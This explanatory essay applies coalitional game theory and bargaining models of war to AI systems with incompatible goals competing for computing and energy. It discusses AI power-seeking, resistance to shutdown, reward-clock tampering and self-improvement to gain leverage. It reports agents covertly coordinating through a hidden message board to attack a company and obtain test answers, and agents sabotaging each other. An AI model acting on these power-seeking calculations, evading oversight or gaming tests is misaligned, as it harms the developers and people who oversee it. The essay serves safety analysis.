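# How AI systems with different goals might form coalitions, and when they would go it alone

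## What does it mean for AI systems to form a coalition?

A coalition of AI systems is a group of systems that act together and divide what they gain. Writers on the subject draw on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on others' choices, and on about twenty years of debate over the ways capable AI systems would pursue their own goals. Most of their claims concern idealised systems that nobody has built. There have been few experiments on real systems, and most are recent.

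Suppose four AI systems of similar strength share a region's data centres and power plants. One aims to prove theorems, one to design drugs, one to forecast the weather and one to trade shares. Each would do better at its own task with all the computers and electricity, but none could take them from the other three acting together. Would the four cooperate at all, given that computing time spent on theorems can't be spent on drugs? Would each have reason to fear that the others will make a deal that leaves it out? And would one do better to avoid the bargaining, quietly improve itself, and come back when it no longer needs partners?

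### Agents, power and winning

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers, and its goals are those outcomes. Saying that an agent "wants" computers describes a pattern in its choices and implies nothing about feelings. Theorists usually also assume that an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and that it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses this model but calls it a substantive assumption, and doubts the usual argument that optimisation must push systems towards behaving this way. Real systems fit the word "agent" to different degrees. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use it only for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems and acknowledge that the boundary is not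 always clear.

Power here means an agent's ability to win a conflict. Much of the AI literature uses the word more broadly, for anything that helps an agent reach its goals, including information and money. The narrow sense lets us express power as a number and add it across allies, so allies with powers of 3 and 4 beat an opponent with a power of 5. Adding is a simplification, since it assumes that allies lose nothing through poor coordination. Self-improvement means a system raising its own capability, by changing itself or by building a more capable successor. It matters here because it can change the agents' power after they have made a bargain.

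A winning coalition is one strong enough to impose its will on everyone outside it. The term comes from the study of voting. *Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007) gives the example of a parliament that needs 50 votes to pass a law and has three parties with 12, 38 and 49 votes. No party can pass a law alone but any two can together, so the party with 12 votes is as useful a partner as the party with 49. Agents are rough equals if none of them can defeat all the others together. The three parties meet that test, since the largest has one vote fewer than the other two combined. The four systems in the opening case therefore need not be closely matched for the same questions to arise.

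### Incompatible goals and opposed goals

Goals are incompatible when the same resources cannot fully meet them all, though a compromise may still suit everyone. Two agents' goals are opposed when any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. The difference is easy to miss because the physical situation can be identical in both cases.

In the table's example, two agents, A and B, have ten units of computing power between them. They can split it evenly, one can seize most of it while the other gives way, or they can fight, which destroys four units and leaves each agent with three. In the middle column, each agent wants computing power for its own project, so its payoff is the number of units it ends up with. In the right-hand column, each wants only to be ahead of the other, and its payoff is five plus half its lead.

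| What happens | Incompatible goals (A, B) | Opposed goals (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A seizes, B gives way | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| B seizes, A gives way | 2, 8 | 2, 8 |
| Fight | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

When the agents' goals are incompatible, both prefer the split to a fight, so they have a reason to negotiate. That doesn't guarantee peace, because A would still rather seize if it expected B to give way. When their goals are opposed, the two payoffs in every row add up to ten, so no agreement can make both agents better off than fighting would.

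Hammond and colleagues hold that in the vast majority of real strategic interactions, the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) reaches a similar view from a standard catalogue of simple two-player games, of which only a small share are pure conflict. That share is weak evidence of how often AI agents would meet each type of game. Still, pure opposition requires an agent that cares only about its rival's loss, which would be an odd goal for anyone to build outside chess and similar contests. The goals of proving theorems and developing drugs, for example, are incompatible without being completely opposed.

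The two-agent table also leaves out alliances against a third agent. When three agents compete for a fixed prize, two of them can gain together at the third's expense, so an alliance can benefit its members even though cooperation among all three would create nothing.

### The coalitional game

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out two theories of games in 1944. Strategic theory is about which moves each player chooses. Coalitional theory leaves out the moves and covers which groups form and how they share the proceeds. A coalitional game has a set of players and a function v that gives each possible group S a value, v(S), which is the total the group can secure by acting together. An outcome also specifies how the members divide that value.

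Joint production is the simplest example. Suppose each finished unit of work takes one unit of computing and one unit of energy. Agent A has plenty of computing but little energy, while agents B and C have the reverse. If a group pools its resources, its value is the number of units it can finish, which is the smaller of its two totals.

| Group S | Computing | Energy | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 |
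| B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| A and B | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| A and C | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| B and C | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Working alone, the three agents produce 2 units each, or 6 in total. Together they produce 12, because their holdings complement each other. B and C produce only 4 as a pair, the same as they would apart, because both are short of the same resource.

The table doesn't show how the agents would divide the 12 units. An equal division gives each agent 4. Another rule, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble. A adds 2 if it comes first, 5 if second and 8 if last, for an average of 5. B and C average 3.5 each. *Computational Coalition Formation*, a textbook chapter by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, presents this rule as a standard of fairness. It is the only rule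 that hands out the whole value, treats interchangeable agents alike, gives nothing to an agent that never contributes, and gives agents who play two games the same total whether the games are treated separately or as one. Self-interested agents might not settle on a fair division, however. A could point out that B and C make only 4 without it, and hold out for more than 5.

These numbers rest on several assumptions, some of which fit AI systems better than others. One is that members can transfer value to each other. Agents can easily transfer units of computing, but if an agent wants some event never to happen, its partners may have no way to give it part of that. Elkind and colleagues give the everyday example of researchers who write a paper together and cannot transfer a promotion to one another. Another assumption is that members keep to their agreement.

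Merging two groups often leaves their members worse off, even though they could in principle carry on as they did apart. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues explain why in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, a 1998 paper on negotiating software. Communication uses resources, and a joint plan may be much harder to compute than two separate ones. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents can form 15 different groups and can divide into separate camps in 15 ways, while ten agents can form 1,023 groups and divide in 115,975 ways.

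The assumption that is hardest to defend for the four systems is that a group's value doesn't depend on what outsiders do. Sandholm and colleagues write that when it does depend on outsiders, the reason is usually shared resources or conflicting goals, and the opening case has both. If the theorem prover and the drug designer form a coalition, what they can secure depends on whether the forecaster and the trader have formed one too. Theorists have a more general model in which a group's value varies with how everyone else is grouped, but it is harder to work with, and Kalai described its literature as "not highly developed". The worked numbers are best read as illustrations of the incentives, not as estimates.

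### One dominant system or several

None of this arises if one system can overrule the rest. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls a world order a "singleton" if it has "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could arise if one system gained a decisive lead, an advantage so large that no coalition of the others could stop it. In the opening case, the drug designer would have a decisive lead if it could defeat the other three combined. It would then have no need to worry about its rivals' alliances or to share.

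A singleton can also form through cooperation. Bostrom's definition covers a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship, and a singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals. So if all four systems formed a coalition that could enforce its rules on every member, the coalition would be a singleton. From the outside, it might look the same as a singleton run by one leading system. The difference matters a great deal to the forecaster, because it would have a share in the coalition but would otherwise get only what the leader allowed.

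Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, citing the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and the prospect of better surveillance. He gave no date, and several comparable powers could bargain and form alliances for a long time first. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how easily a single system could pull ahead of the others.

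### How AI writers came to the question

The usual starting point is an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro considered a system with a harmless goal, such as winning at chess, and asked what else it would do to achieve that goal. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games, so it has reason to resist. A faster algorithm would improve all its future play, so it has reason to modify itself. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro added that a system with almost any goal can do more with extra "space, time, free energy and matter". Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The argument is based on what would be rational for such a system and has not been tested by experiment.

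The argument begins with one system, but the resources it wants may already belong to others. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination, and murder as ways of getting them. Which of these an agent would choose must depend on how strong the owners are and whom they can call on for help. Carl Shulman had already addressed part of this question in a 2010 reply to Omohundro.

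Philosophers have since questioned the first step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents would pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they would do so to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse to sacrifice the rest for one. As evidence, Thorstad reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to give people tumours for research when asked to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer fast. This is weak support, because what a model writes about a hypothetical may not match what it does, but the conceptual point holds without it. That point mostly concerns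 how far agents would go, so four systems with scruples about using force would still have computers and electricity to bargain over.

Tarsney defends a more modest version of Omohundro's claim. In a formal model, power does help agents with most possible goals, but one often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. In those cases, the result cannot be used to predict the agent's behavior. It is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Agents of roughly equal power have no such chance on their own, but a winning coalition might give its members one, which suggests that Omohundro's argument could matter most when alliances form.

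For years, discussion of AI coalitions was about hypothetical machines. Large teams of agents now exist, but most share a goal. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at once on a famous problem about fluid flow. They solved it about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages. These agents shared a task and had nothing to divide among themselves. Agents have also teamed up without being asked. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board while attacking the company Hugging Face, and began to call themselves a "swarm". These agents also shared a goal, which was to get the answers to their test.

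Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work well when they can treat one another as tools but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. It also reports that agents often sabotaged each other when given conflicting instructions. Research on alliances among agents with different goals has barely started. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) quotes an earlier study acknowledging that its games had only two or three players, too few to study coalition formation.

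## Why would agents with incompatible goals cooperate?

Agents with incompatible goals have a reason to cooperate because fighting destroys things that both sides want. If two systems fight over a group of data centres, they will damage some of them and use computing power on attack and defence, and the winner gets only what is left. Both would do better by agreeing to divide the data centres according to their chances of winning. This argument rests on a model of idealised agents. Political scientists developed it to study wars between states, and writers on AI have borrowed it.

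### The bargaining range

Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. They are equally strong, so each would win a fight with probability 0.5, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. The winner would get 0.8, so each agent expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a fight. Each should therefore accept any share above 0.4, which leaves up to 0.6 for the other. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting, and this interval is the bargaining range.

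The example comes from the philosopher Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, and it works for other numbers too. If A wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, A expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Both therefore prefer a deal to fighting if A's share is between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (Goldstein's text mistakenly gives the upper end as B's share.) The width of this range is always d, the fraction that a fight would destroy. Such deals also exist when the agents are unequal. If A wins with probability 0.7 and d is 0.2, the range runs from 0.56 to 0.76, so B gets less than before but still more than it would expect from fighting.

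The range of deals that both agents prefer to war doesn't depend on what they hold at the start. Suppose A has only 0.1 of the prize now and would rather fight than keep that share. B also expects only 0.4 from a war, so it would do better to hand over 0.35 and keep 0.55. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, complained that earlier theories explained why a state might find war attractive, but not why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred to war.

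In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. This result depends on three assumptions: there is some true probability that each side would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided.

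The range means that a deal is possible, but it doesn't determine which deal the agents will reach. If A can make one final offer and knows exactly what B would accept, A will ask for 0.6 and get it. If A is overwhelmingly strong, peace is worth very little to B. For example, if A would win with probability 0.99 and a fight would destroy only a hundredth of the prize, A's share under a deal would be between about 0.98 and 0.99. Goldstein leaves such cases out, comparing them to people stepping on ant-hills. The argument matters most for agents that could do each other serious damage.

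### How much would an agent risk to get everything?

Omohundro's argument suggests that a capable AI would try to take what others have. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that an AI is much less of a threat when it might win a conflict but can't be confident of winning. Such an AI is less likely to succeed if it attacks, and has less reason to try. Shulman was writing about conflict between AI and humanity, but the reasoning depends only on odds and payoffs, so it should also apply to conflict between AIs.

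For Shulman, whether an agent cooperates depends mainly on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with the utilities of successful and failed aggression. To put this in symbols, let s be the share of resources that an agent gets by cooperating, q its chance of winning a conflict, f the share it keeps if it loses, and u its utility function. The agent fights if q·u(1) + (1 − q)·u(f) is greater than u(s).

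Take the four systems that share a region's data centres and power plants. An even split gives each of them s = 0.25. Suppose first that a loser keeps nothing, so f = 0. What an agent does then depends on how much it values going from a quarter of the resources to all of them:

| How utility depends on the share x | u(0.25) | Fights if q is above (f = 0) | Fights if q is above (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
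| Linear: u = x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Square root: u = √x | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Nearly satisfied: u rises steadily to 0.98 at a quarter, then slowly to 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The linear agent values the whole at four times as much as a quarter, so a one-in-four chance of winning is enough to tempt it to fight. The square-root agent values the whole at only twice as much as a quarter, so it needs better than even odds. The third agent already has nearly everything it wants and would fight only if it were almost certain to win. If a loser keeps a tenth of the resources, as in the last column, losing is less bad and the first two agents would fight at much lower odds.

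These thresholds ignore the damage from fighting. In a free-for-all among four equals, each has a one-in-four chance of winning, so the linear agent is indifferent between fighting and sharing equally. If the fight destroys a fifth of the resources, the agent expects 0.2 of the original total from fighting and 0.25 from sharing, so even this agent prefers to share.

Reluctance to gamble also widens the bargaining range. If the two equals from the earlier example both have square-root utility, a fight gives each an even chance of 0.8 or nothing, which they value the same as a guaranteed 0.2. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them between 0.2 and 0.8 to a fight, a range three times as wide as before. Spite narrows the range. If the agents are risk-neutral but each subtracts half of its rival's share from its own, the range is only about 0.47 to 0.53. If each subtracts all of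 its rival's share, their goals are opposed and the range disappears.

So it matters a lot which kind of agent AI systems would be. A later abstract by Shulman, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, argues that aversion to risking resources is "a convergent result of diverse utility functions", apart from a narrow class of exceptions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better. Salamon's talk on joint work with Shulman, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, illustrated the idea with an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the AI will prefer that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of everything. If reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, it will prefer the 10% chance, which is worth a hundred billion times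 as much to it as the certain trillionth.

Salamon then argued that an AI with an even larger appetite for resources might become cautious again. Its best hope would be the tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. It would need to run physics experiments to find out, and owning the whole universe might not make it proportionally better at these than owning part of it. This argument multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous payoffs, so it's hard to treat as a forecast. The exceptions may also be less unusual than the abstract implies. The share-trading system in the opening case might value each extra unit of profit as much as the last, which would make it a linear agent.

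### Making cooperation more attractive

Shulman made two proposals for cases where nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. The first is to build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. In the table, this moves an agent from the first row to the third. This helps especially when several agents must share, because an agent that needs only a tenth of the resources leaves nine tenths for the others. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives AI developers similar advice, partly because a satisfied system has less to gain from disempowering them.

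Salamon also considered an agent that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans a fight, since a fight would take longer than that. But the next second is hard to define, because if the designers use a clock, the agent may tamper with it.

Shulman's second proposal is to make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an agent gets by cooperating and what it gets by conquest. One way is to offer the agent a larger share. If s rises from 0.25 to 0.4, the linear agent fights only if q is above 0.4, and the square-root agent only if q is above 0.63. But four agents can't all get 0.4, because the shares can't add up to more than 1. The other way is to make conquest worth less. With s at 0.25, if the others could commit to ruining half of the resources before giving them up, the thresholds would rise to 0.5 and 0.71. But if this threat failed to deter an attack,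 half of the resources would be lost.

Everything so far assumes that the agent will receive its share. Salamon pointed out that people might break their promise to an AI, or society might be too unstable to keep it. The same doubts apply to deals between AI systems. An agent that gives the deal a 60% chance of holding, and expects nothing if it collapses, should multiply u(s) by 0.6. Even if a quarter of the resources would satisfy the agent completely, it will then fight if its chance of winning is above 60%. So satiable goals make an agent easier to bargain with, but they don't help much if it can't trust its partners.

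### Hidden strength and bluffing

Fearon considers three reasons why rational parties might fight even if there is always a deal that both prefer: each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, they cannot commit to the deal, or the stakes are indivisible. He finds the third much less convincing than the other two.

Private information can eliminate the bargaining range by making both sides overconfident. For example, A and B might be competing for a prize worth 1, a fifth of which would be destroyed in a fight. If each puts its own chance of winning at 0.75, each expects 0.6 from fighting, and no split gives both that much. If each puts its chance at 0.6, each expects only 0.48, so both would still prefer an even split to a fight.

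According to Fearon, two fully rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate of how a war would go, so any disagreement must come from something that only one side knows. They could resolve it by sharing what they know, but each gains by seeming stronger or more willing to fight than it is. If side A demanded less whenever side B said it was ready for war, B would always say so, and A would learn nothing. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were confident of their superiority and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning. Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe anything Japan announced about its own strength.

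War can also happen when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A knows that a fight would be even and would leave A with 0.4 on average, but does not know how much it would hurt B. There is a 70% chance that B would accept 0.2 to avoid a fight, and a 30% chance that B would accept no less than 0.4. If A demands 0.6, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.8, it has a 70% chance of getting 0.8 and a 30% chance of a fight worth 0.4, for an average of 0.68. Since this is more than 0.6, A demands 0.8 and accepts a 30% risk of war.

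Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between AIs and humans. There is no obvious way to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, and there are no past AI–human wars to learn from. Even the developers have little insight into how their systems reach decisions. People may also be overconfident because they doubt that an AI could be a real opponent. Some of these reasons apply less to a conflict between two AI systems, which might work at similar speeds and have similar weaknesses, though they would still have no track record of fighting each other.

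AI systems might have a remedy that states lack, though. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that an agent could let a rival inspect a copy of it. If the agent feared that this would expose a weakness, copies of both agents could examine each other and report only what the bargain required. Agents that can prove how strong they are will sometimes all do so, because strong agents have a reason to offer proof and an agent that declines looks weak.

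This depends on systems that are transparent enough to inspect, and Clifton doubts that early ones would be. An agent that stopped to build a more transparent successor might fall dangerously behind in the meantime. The only way to find out how willing very complex agents are to fight may be to run simulations that take a lot of computing power. These arguments suggest that AI would probably make the information problem worse at first. The problem could later become easier to solve than it has ever been for states, but that is much more speculative.

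### Deals that one side will later break

The earlier table of ten units of computing power shows a commitment problem. Each agent gets more by grabbing, whatever the other does. If A and B choose without seeing each other's move, they fight and get 3 units each, although their bargaining range runs from 3 to 7. Both would prefer an even split, but neither can rely on the other to stick to it. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

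Commitment is even harder when the disputed resource is a source of power. Goldstein's examples include the Golan Heights, high ground that gave whoever held it a military advantage. Data centres are similar for the four systems, because computing power would help an agent both do its task and win a fight.

Conceding resources to a rival can be dangerous because it weakens an agent's position in later bargaining, as a simple model shows. Suppose an agent's chance of winning a fight always equals its share of the computing power, and fighting destroys a fifth of the total. A and B start with half each. In each round, A demands as much as B will concede, and B considers only the present round. Fighting would give B an even chance of winning the remaining 0.8, which is worth 0.4, so B accepts a share of 0.4. Its chance of winning is then 0.4 and a fight is worth only 0.32, so in the next round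 it accepts 0.32. After ten rounds B has about 0.05. If B foresees this, it will fight at the start, while its chances are still even. A could prevent that fight by promising to take no more than 0.6, but once B was weaker, A would gain by breaking the promise.

A could also take smaller steps, so that B never quite has a reason to fight. Goldstein cites a 1996 paper by Fearon arguing that rational parties may be able to keep the peace this way when power shifts continuously. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, and Goldstein expects AI to produce them, because new abilities can appear abruptly in training and systems may be able to improve themselves. Self-improvement is also hard to compromise on, because allowing even a little of it allows a small shift in power, which may give rivals a reason to attack before the shift happens.

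This is the cause of war that AI seems most likely to strengthen, at least while capabilities are changing quickly, and also the one it might do the most to remedy. Clifton suggests that agents could show each other what commitments they have in place, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But partial progress could backfire, because agents that get better at making believable commitments may make more threats, and so have to carry out more of them.

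### Stakes that are hard to split

Some disputes are over things that can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne in Fearon's example, which only one prince could occupy. The parties can still usually reach a settlement by paying compensation, taking turns or drawing lots. Fearon notes that Mafia families apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Suppose A and B draw lots for an indivisible prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 they expect from a fight. After the draw, though, the loser has nothing and could still get 0.4 on average by fighting. The lottery therefore prevents a fight only if something binds the loser to accept the result. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, not a separate cause of war.

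The four systems' main stakes, computing power and electricity, are easy to divide. Other stakes between AI systems, such as an off-switch, might not be. An agent that lets a rival hold the switch has given up much of its power, even if the rival rarely uses it. An agent with a single goal may also be harder to compensate than a state, which cares about many things and can trade one for another. But if Omohundro is right, most agents will accept extra resources as compensation. If Powell is right, better ways to commit to agreements would also resolve most of these cases.

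### Disagreeing about what is fair

Agents that could prove their strength and bind themselves to any deal would still have to choose one deal from the many that would benefit them all. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even superintelligent bargainers could fail to agree on one, because different rules for choosing can all be reasonable.

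Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.7, and both agents prefer a deal to fighting if A's share is between 0.56 and 0.76. If they split equally what they save by not fighting, A gets 0.66. If their shares match their chances of winning, A gets 0.70. But if A refuses anything less than 0.70 and B refuses to let it have more than 0.66, they will fight over a difference of 0.04, even though both would be better off under either rule than in a war.

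An agent known to accept any offer that is better than fighting will get the worst of those offers. It therefore has a reason to commit in advance to rejecting offers it considers unfair, even if they are better than fighting, and its rival has the same reason. Training could also give systems this habit without anyone intending it. Negotiating over which rule of fairness to use might not help, since each rule favours one side and the agents would also need to agree on how to choose between them.

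The Center on Long-Term Risk also questions whether capable agents with the same information would reach the same beliefs. They might start from different assumptions about how others behave, perhaps because of random differences in training, and later evidence might never settle which was right. One agent could then make a serious threat that the other took for a bluff. This undermines Fearon's explanation of disagreement about relative power, which assumes that fully rational parties disagree only if one knows something the other does not. If the Center is right, two AI systems could share all their data and still expect different results from a war.

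The closest experimental evidence comes from studies of people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. The Center cites a 2005 study in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students. In most studies of games between members of different cultures, people cooperated less than they did within their own culture. The Center calls this finding only weak evidence for its view, because distrust of strangers could explain it equally well.

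Clifton mentions several ways to limit the damage, including a method that Yudkowsky proposed for agents with different standards of fairness. An agent refuses unfair offers just often enough that the other gains nothing by making them. Suppose the two equals each expect 0.4 from a fight, and A demands 0.6 when B thinks 0.5 is fair. B can accept slightly less than half of the time. A then expects slightly less than the 0.5 it would get by proposing the split B considers fair. If A sincerely believes that 0.6 is fair and won't lower its demand, the two will still fight about half of the time.

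More intelligence may not solve this problem, and the Center thinks developers are better placed to solve it than the systems they build. Developers who don't yet know which rule would favour their own system have less reason to argue over the choice. They could agree on compatible bargaining rules, or train and test their systems against one another before release. Systems built independently by different developers are the most likely to fail to reach agreement, because their training would not have rewarded them for agreeing with each other.

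## Why do rough equals fear being left out?

When two agents bargain, neither can make a deal without the other, but with three or more, some can make a deal without the rest. Each agent then has to worry about whether it will be included as well as how much it will get. Rough equals have good reason to worry, because each would lose to the others combined. Most of the reasoning here comes from mathematical models, and most of the experimental evidence is about students, not AI systems.

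### A prize that any two of three can take

Suppose agents A, B and C are equally powerful and all want a prize worth 1. Any two of them can take the whole prize from the third at no cost. In the notation of coalitional games, v(S) is 1 for any pair and for all three together, and 0 for an agent on its own.

The core of a game is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away. This game has an empty core. If a division were in the core, A and B would have to get at least 1 between them, since otherwise they would break away and take 1. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. Adding these three requirements counts each agent's share twice, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide.

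The bargaining can therefore keep cycling from one coalition to another. If the agents start with a third each, A and B can both gain by dropping C and taking half each. C now has nothing, so it can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. That leaves A with nothing, so A can offer C 0.5. An excluded agent can always tempt an insider this way, because at least one insider has no more than half of the prize, and the outsider would rather give up most of the prize than get none.

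The same problem affects any group of rough equals competing for a prize that the winners can take whole. If the other agents together could take the prize from A, a division in the core would have to give them all of it and leave A with nothing. Exact ties aside, this is true of every agent in a group of rough equals, so every agent would have to get nothing, which is impossible if they divide the whole prize. The four systems that share a region's data centres and power plants are in this position. If one of them had a decisive lead, the only stable division would give it everything.

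Each agent also has a reason to hurry. Before anyone has agreed, A might think the three possible pairs are equally likely. It then has a two-thirds chance of getting half the prize and a one-third chance of getting nothing, an average of a third of the prize. A firm offer of 0.4 is better, so A should take it instead of holding out for half and risking that B and C sign first.

*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model of this kind. One of three players, picked at random, proposes how to divide a prize. The proposal passes if two players vote for it. If it fails, a proposer is again picked at random. Each player expects a third of the prize from another round, so a partner will accept a third now. The proposer keeps two thirds and the remaining player gets nothing.

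Fear of exclusion can even make a player who looks strong accept nothing. In another of their examples, Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing a dollar by majority vote. Everyone knows that Alice will propose first, then Bob, then Carol. If all three proposals fail, Alice gets 20 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 40. Carol seems to have the best position. If the bargaining reached her turn, she would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, which is cheaper than Bob's, and keep 80. But Bob proposes before her, and he also needs to give Alice only 20 cents, so he would keep 80 and leave Carol with nothing. Carol can foresee this, so she will vote for Alice's proposal even if Alice keeps the whole dollar, or all but a cent of it.

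In these models, a deal is final once it passes. If agents can break deals, an insider who accepts a better offer takes a risk. Suppose A and B have half each and B leaves for C's offer of 0.6. A and C now have 0 and 0.4, so both would gain by pairing up for half each, and B would end up with nothing. Any division other than an even split between two agents can be undone in this way, because two of the three must have less than half each and both can gain by sharing the prize equally.

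Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution for coalitional games uses this idea. Damiani's *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (2026) explains that the solution is a set of divisions in which no division beats another, and every division outside the set is beaten by at least one inside it. Here, the three even splits between two agents form such a set. An insider who can see this far ahead has a reason to stay with its partner, but the theory doesn't determine which agent the other two will leave out.

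All of this assumes that the winners lose nothing by excluding someone. If taking C's share by force destroys a fifth of the prize, A and B get 0.4 each, which is still more than a third, so C still has reason to worry. If it destroys more than a third, they each get less than an equal three-way split would give them, so nobody gains by breaking away. With four equal agents, where it takes three to beat one, the threshold is a quarter. The winners can also lose by excluding someone when the agents are more productive together. In the earlier example of joint production, three agents finish 12 units but no pair can finish more than 7. If each gets 4, any pair already has 8, so no pair would leave.

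### Why winning coalitions might stay small

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that winning coalitions tend to be no larger than they need to be. His "size principle" is that "only minimum winning coalitions occur" if the players are rational, have perfect information and can pay one another, and if their gains and losses always cancel out.

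Intuitively, surplus members take a share of the prize without helping to win it. Suppose five equal agents want a prize that any three can take. Three winners would get a third each and four would get a quarter each, so any three members of a group of four would gain by dropping the fourth. In Kalai's parliament, the smallest winning coalition leaves out the largest party. It joins the parties with 12 and 38 votes, which together have exactly the 50 they need.

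Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, found a difficulty in how Riker's proof gets from what a coalition wins as a whole to what each member wins. Suppose the fourth agent in the example expects the others to drop it and offers to stay for a share of 0.01. The other three would then gain almost nothing by expelling it. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, replied that Riker's principle looks better when combined with a particular theory of how such games are solved. Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, concluded that the principle is valid only for a very restricted class of games, and that votes in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate it. The votes are weaker evidence than the mathematics, since many representatives may support a bill because they like it, not because they expect a share of a fixed prize.

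The principle is also less convincing when its conditions don't hold. If extra members make the prize bigger, as in the joint production example, the others lose by excluding them. Uncertainty also favours larger coalitions. Suppose three of the five agents would win with probability 0.7, and four with probability 0.95. Each member of a group of three can expect about 0.233 of the prize (0.7 ÷ 3), while each member of a group of four can expect slightly more, about 0.238 (0.95 ÷ 4). Riker allowed for this in his version for real politics, which says that coalitions are as large as the participants *believe* they must be.

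The game theorist Martin Shubik, who refereed the manuscript, objected that it relied too heavily on pure conflict. According to Damiani, Shubik thought the key point was that political interaction goes on for an indeterminate time and that only limited stretches of it are pure conflict. An agent that expects to need allies later may therefore do well to keep one it doesn't need now.

### Joining the strongest or joining against it

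So far, a partner matters only if it brings enough power to win. When the agents differ in strength, a weaker one must also choose whether to ally with the strongest agent (called "bandwagoning" in international relations) or with the others against it ("balancing"). *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) cites historical work finding that states have often balanced when a dominant power threatened to emerge.

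Engle (2008), in *Agent Models of Political Interactions*, observes the same pattern in the board game Risk, where several or even all of the other players unite against whoever is ahead until someone else takes the lead. But Engle also argues that history refutes the theory of the balance of power, because shifting alliances led to two world wars and eventually left one country dominant. In both wars, though, large alliances fought the strongest aggressors, so the wars are poor evidence that states don't balance and better evidence that balancing doesn't keep the peace.

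An experiment by Ke and colleagues shows when each choice works better. At Wuhan University, 240 participants played a game in groups of four, with one strong player and three weak ones. Each weak player had 4 votes, and the strong player had 7 in some sessions and 9 in others. Either way, a majority required the strong player and one weak player, or all three weak players.

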